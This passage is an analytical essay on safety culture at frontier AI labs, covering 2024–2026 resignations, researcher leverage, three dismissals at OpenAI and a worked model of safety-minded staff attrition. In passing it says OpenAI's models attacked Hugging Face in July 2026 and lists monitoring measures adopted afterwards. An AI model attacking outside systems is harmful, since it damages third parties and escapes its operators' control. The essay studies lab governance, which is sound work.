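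The complaint about computing power is the most useful part, because anyone with access to OpenAI's records could check what share the team received. Better formation couldn't have fixed the problem, because Leike's team already cared about safety and caring more wouldn't have got it more computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, said that by that August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the dangers of highly capable AI remained. Fortune (2024) names eight who had recently gone, including a co-founder, John Schulman. Many departures are better evidence than one, because private reasons are less likely to explain them all. But the eight decisions weren't independent, since colleagues persuade one another and rival labs recruit from the same team. Leike himself joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

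In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. The newsletter armageddonprose, which despises such letters and complains that they never explain the danger, quotes the passage in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. Sharma's words are relevant to formation because Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. But he mentions no specific launch, test or decision in the passage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure led to a dangerous choice or just made the job unpleasant.

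The same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a New York Times article that criticised the company's move into advertising. The newsletter Memorandum groups both departures, and others, into a "safety brain drain", although the complaints were very different. Hitzig objected to a business decision, which a company can get wrong even if everyone testing its models is scrupulous. Her resignation is some evidence about OpenAI's incentives, but very little about whether its testers report odd scores.

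### Two explanations from inside

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 bears more directly on whether forming people is enough, because he compared two labs. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff had understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

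Coxon thought Anthropic irresponsible too. A supporter of formation could take the remark about OpenAI as a reason to teach its staff better, but on Coxon's account, success would only make OpenAI more like Anthropic. His description of Anthropic closely matches the racing game, in which two labs that distrust each other race out of a sense of duty. If he is right, a lab can succeed on knowledge and attitudes, the first two levels of evaluation, and still make the choice its staff fear.

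Coxon's complaint, however, is about whether to build a more powerful model at all, not about how staff handle a strange test result. Anthropic's staff could be racing and still be very good at reporting anomalies and refusing to skip tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, which is an argument for outside rules.

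His comparison is also weaker because he saw OpenAI first. Its staff may have taken the stakes more seriously by the time he wrote, especially after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Someone who moves to a lab known for caution may also remember the old one as worse than it was.

David Robinson gave a different explanation when he left OpenAI the next month. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and led the work on safety reports for 12 launches. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his resignation, he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework. Yet he argued that specific rules and new laws wouldn't be enough, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports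 quits* (2026) reports.

Robinson criticized how OpenAI worked rather than his colleagues' characters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company was sprinting between launches and failing to take enough care. He said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". On Edgar Schein's account of culture, that kind of success would lead a company to assume it can always fix faults afterwards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's objection that the inevitable failures become more serious as the technology becomes more capable.

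He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He used the word "culture", and though most of this is organisational change, part of it is formation, because people have to learn to work that way. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies taught one another by lending staff to inspect each other's plants. AI labs could hire people from such industries, though someone trained on reactors would have to learn which of their habits suit a product that changes every few months.

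The two explanations can both be true. Coxon worked among people who train models and Robinson among people who report on their safety, and those groups may differ a good deal in how much they worry. But the explanations can be tested because they predict different behavior. If OpenAI's main problem were that staff hadn't grasped the stakes, its worried teams should be much more careful than its unworried ones. If Robinson is right, even the worried teams will miss things when a launch is near.

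### How the companies replied

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures are sensible responses to the Hugging Face attack, but none of them slows the pace of launches, which was Robinson's main complaint. OpenAI had just shelved one launch over its test results, which is a better answer to him.

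According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon's letter "much more than I disagree", and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. These positions are consistent if no lab can safely stop alone. Persuading Anthropic's leaders of the danger would therefore probably change little, because they are already persuaded. They would act differently only if they expected different behavior from their rivals.

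### Those who stayed

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

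This is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than Coxon's letter alone, since Hubinger and Marks had nothing to gain by embarrassing their employer. If Marks is right about seniority, it also rules out the simple story that worried juniors can't get careless bosses to listen. It doesn't show that working there causes the worry. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared AI, and many of them are now senior staff.

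Their frankness also suggests that Anthropic's staff can voice an alarming opinion without expecting punishment. But smaller objections may be harder to raise. A researcher who posts that AI might kill everyone isn't blaming a colleague or delaying a product, whereas one who says that tomorrow's launch should wait is criticising a particular manager's plan. The difficult objections at the bank, the oil rig and Thiokol were all criticisms of that specific kind. Tech Brew (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker of often wondering whether "maybe we should just stop", but a person can have that doubt for years and still approve every launch.

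In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond the few who quit. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it gets safer as more people do it, so the letter doesn't show that all 1,300 would refuse to sign off a launch. Most of the labs' many thousands of employees didn't sign. Some of them may have disagreed, and others may have been afraid or busy.

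The signatories' request also addresses the racing problem better than an appeal to conscience would, because a tool that slows every lab removes the fear that a rival will get ahead. The race continued in the meantime. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

### Why some researchers have power

The best AI researchers have more leverage when they protest than employees in most industries, whose employers can replace them. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that labs can't improve their models without highly specialised people, who are extremely scarce and can leave for a rival the next week. In 2025, competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept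 regulation to keep these researchers.

Suppose that losing one researcher would delay a lab's next model by a week, and that a week is worth $50 million. The lab should be willing to give up almost that much, in pay or in changes to its policies, to keep the researcher. A tester it could replace within a month for $100,000 has about one five-hundredth of that bargaining power. So the people with the most influence are those who do most to make models more capable, and they may not be the ones who see the dangerous-capability scores. Contractors who label data or check outputs have almost no influence.

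There are signs that researchers have used the power their scarcity gives them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company has backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy.

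It is hard to say who is right, because the staff have a reason to exaggerate their influence and OpenAI has a reason to play it down. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. This supports the staff's account, but blaming researchers may also be a convenient way to explain why OpenAI stopped agreeing with the administration. Curi's sources close to the companies say executives were also responding to safety incidents and a public backlash. A company that thinks regulation is coming anyway may also back a bill to shape it.

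If staff did change these policies, an institutional norm worked, since colleagues applied the pressure and no rule required the company to listen. But staff power is fragile because it depends on a shortage of researchers that could end, and the automated AI development that worried the July signatories would help to end it. A lab that can do its research with AI will have less reason to care whether its researchers approve. Staff who want lasting influence would do better to use their power now to get formal rights, such as a vote on launches, than to count on being hard to replace.

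### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". The company didn't name them, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), which adds that all three had been posting about AI safety in recent weeks. The Journal also reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

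Less than three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI may have tolerated criticism and punished only a breach of confidentiality, as it says, or it may have looked harder for breaches among people who had criticised it. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the three had shared and how the company had treated less outspoken employees who did something similar.

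Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made much the same point. He didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he said the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a drastic step was justified. The usual reasons for secrecy are much weaker if the information was a worrying test result and the recipient was an organisation whose job is to evaluate models.

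The dismissals may affect other staff whichever account is true. A just culture depends on staff knowing where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is, and OpenAI said in its statement only that three colleagues had crossed it. Cautious researchers may stop discussing even permitted matters with outside evaluators. The law offers them little reassurance, because California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by describing the kind of information involved and which channel the researchers should have used.

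### Leaving or staying

A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. There is a reasonable case for leaving, since a lab needs skilled people to compete, it benefits from the reputation of staff who voice their worries in public, and people outside can speak more freely. The case for staying is that the lab will replace those who leave, perhaps with people who care less about safety, and that someone who has left can't rerun a test.

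A hypothetical example shows how much resignations could change a lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom are especially concerned about safety. Each year 25% of this group leaves, compared with 10% of the other staff. The lab fills every vacancy, and 20% of its hires are especially concerned about safety, the same share as at the start.

In the first year, 50 safety-minded people and 80 others leave. The 130 replacements include 26 who are safety-minded, so the group falls to 200 − 50 + 26 = 176. If S is the size of the group in one year, its size in the next is

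0.75S + 0.2 × [0.25S + 0.1 × (1,000 − S)] = 0.78S + 20

The group stops shrinking when S = 0.78S + 20, which gives S = 20 / 0.22 ≈ 91. The lab would lose more than half of its safety-minded staff without hiring any less carefully or dismissing anyone. The table shows the effect of other leaving rates, with everything else the same.

| Safety-minded staff who leave each year | After one year | After three years | Eventually |
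|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like everyone else | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 25% | 176 | 143 | 91 |
| 50% | 136 | 77 | 48 |

The numbers are invented, but safety-minded staff may plausibly leave at a higher rate than others. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost nearly half of its researchers working on the dangers of highly capable AI within months, and the investment advisers who had studied more ethics were more likely to leave employers involved in scandals. Such departures would also make it harder for the remaining safety-minded staff to object, because people speak up more easily when somebody agrees with them. If the lab assigned its staff at random to teams of ten, 62% of teams would at first have at least two safety-minded members, but only 23% would once the number of safety-minded staff had fallen to 91.

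Formation could offset this. To keep the group at 200, the lab would have to win over 24 of the other 800 each year, or 3% of them, which seems achievable for a good programme. It could instead raise the safety-minded share of new hires from 20% to about 38%. But if newcomers adapt to their colleagues as readily as the cardiologists did, some of the 200 will stop worrying without leaving, and the group will shrink faster than in the table. The calculation also leaves out growth. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, its hiring choices will matter much more than resignations.

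None of this refutes Bengio, because someone who wants to slow a lab down may not mind if it becomes a worse place to work. A departure slows the lab more when the person is hard to replace. Scarce researchers can therefore do more than other staff by leaving, but also by staying, since executives listen to them for fear of losing them. That fear will fade if nobody ever leaves. Scarce researchers can influence a decision by telling managers beforehand that they would resign over it, but not by resigning afterwards. The tester who sees the odd score the night before a launch usually has no such leverage, and the lab can still launch on schedule if that person quits in protest.
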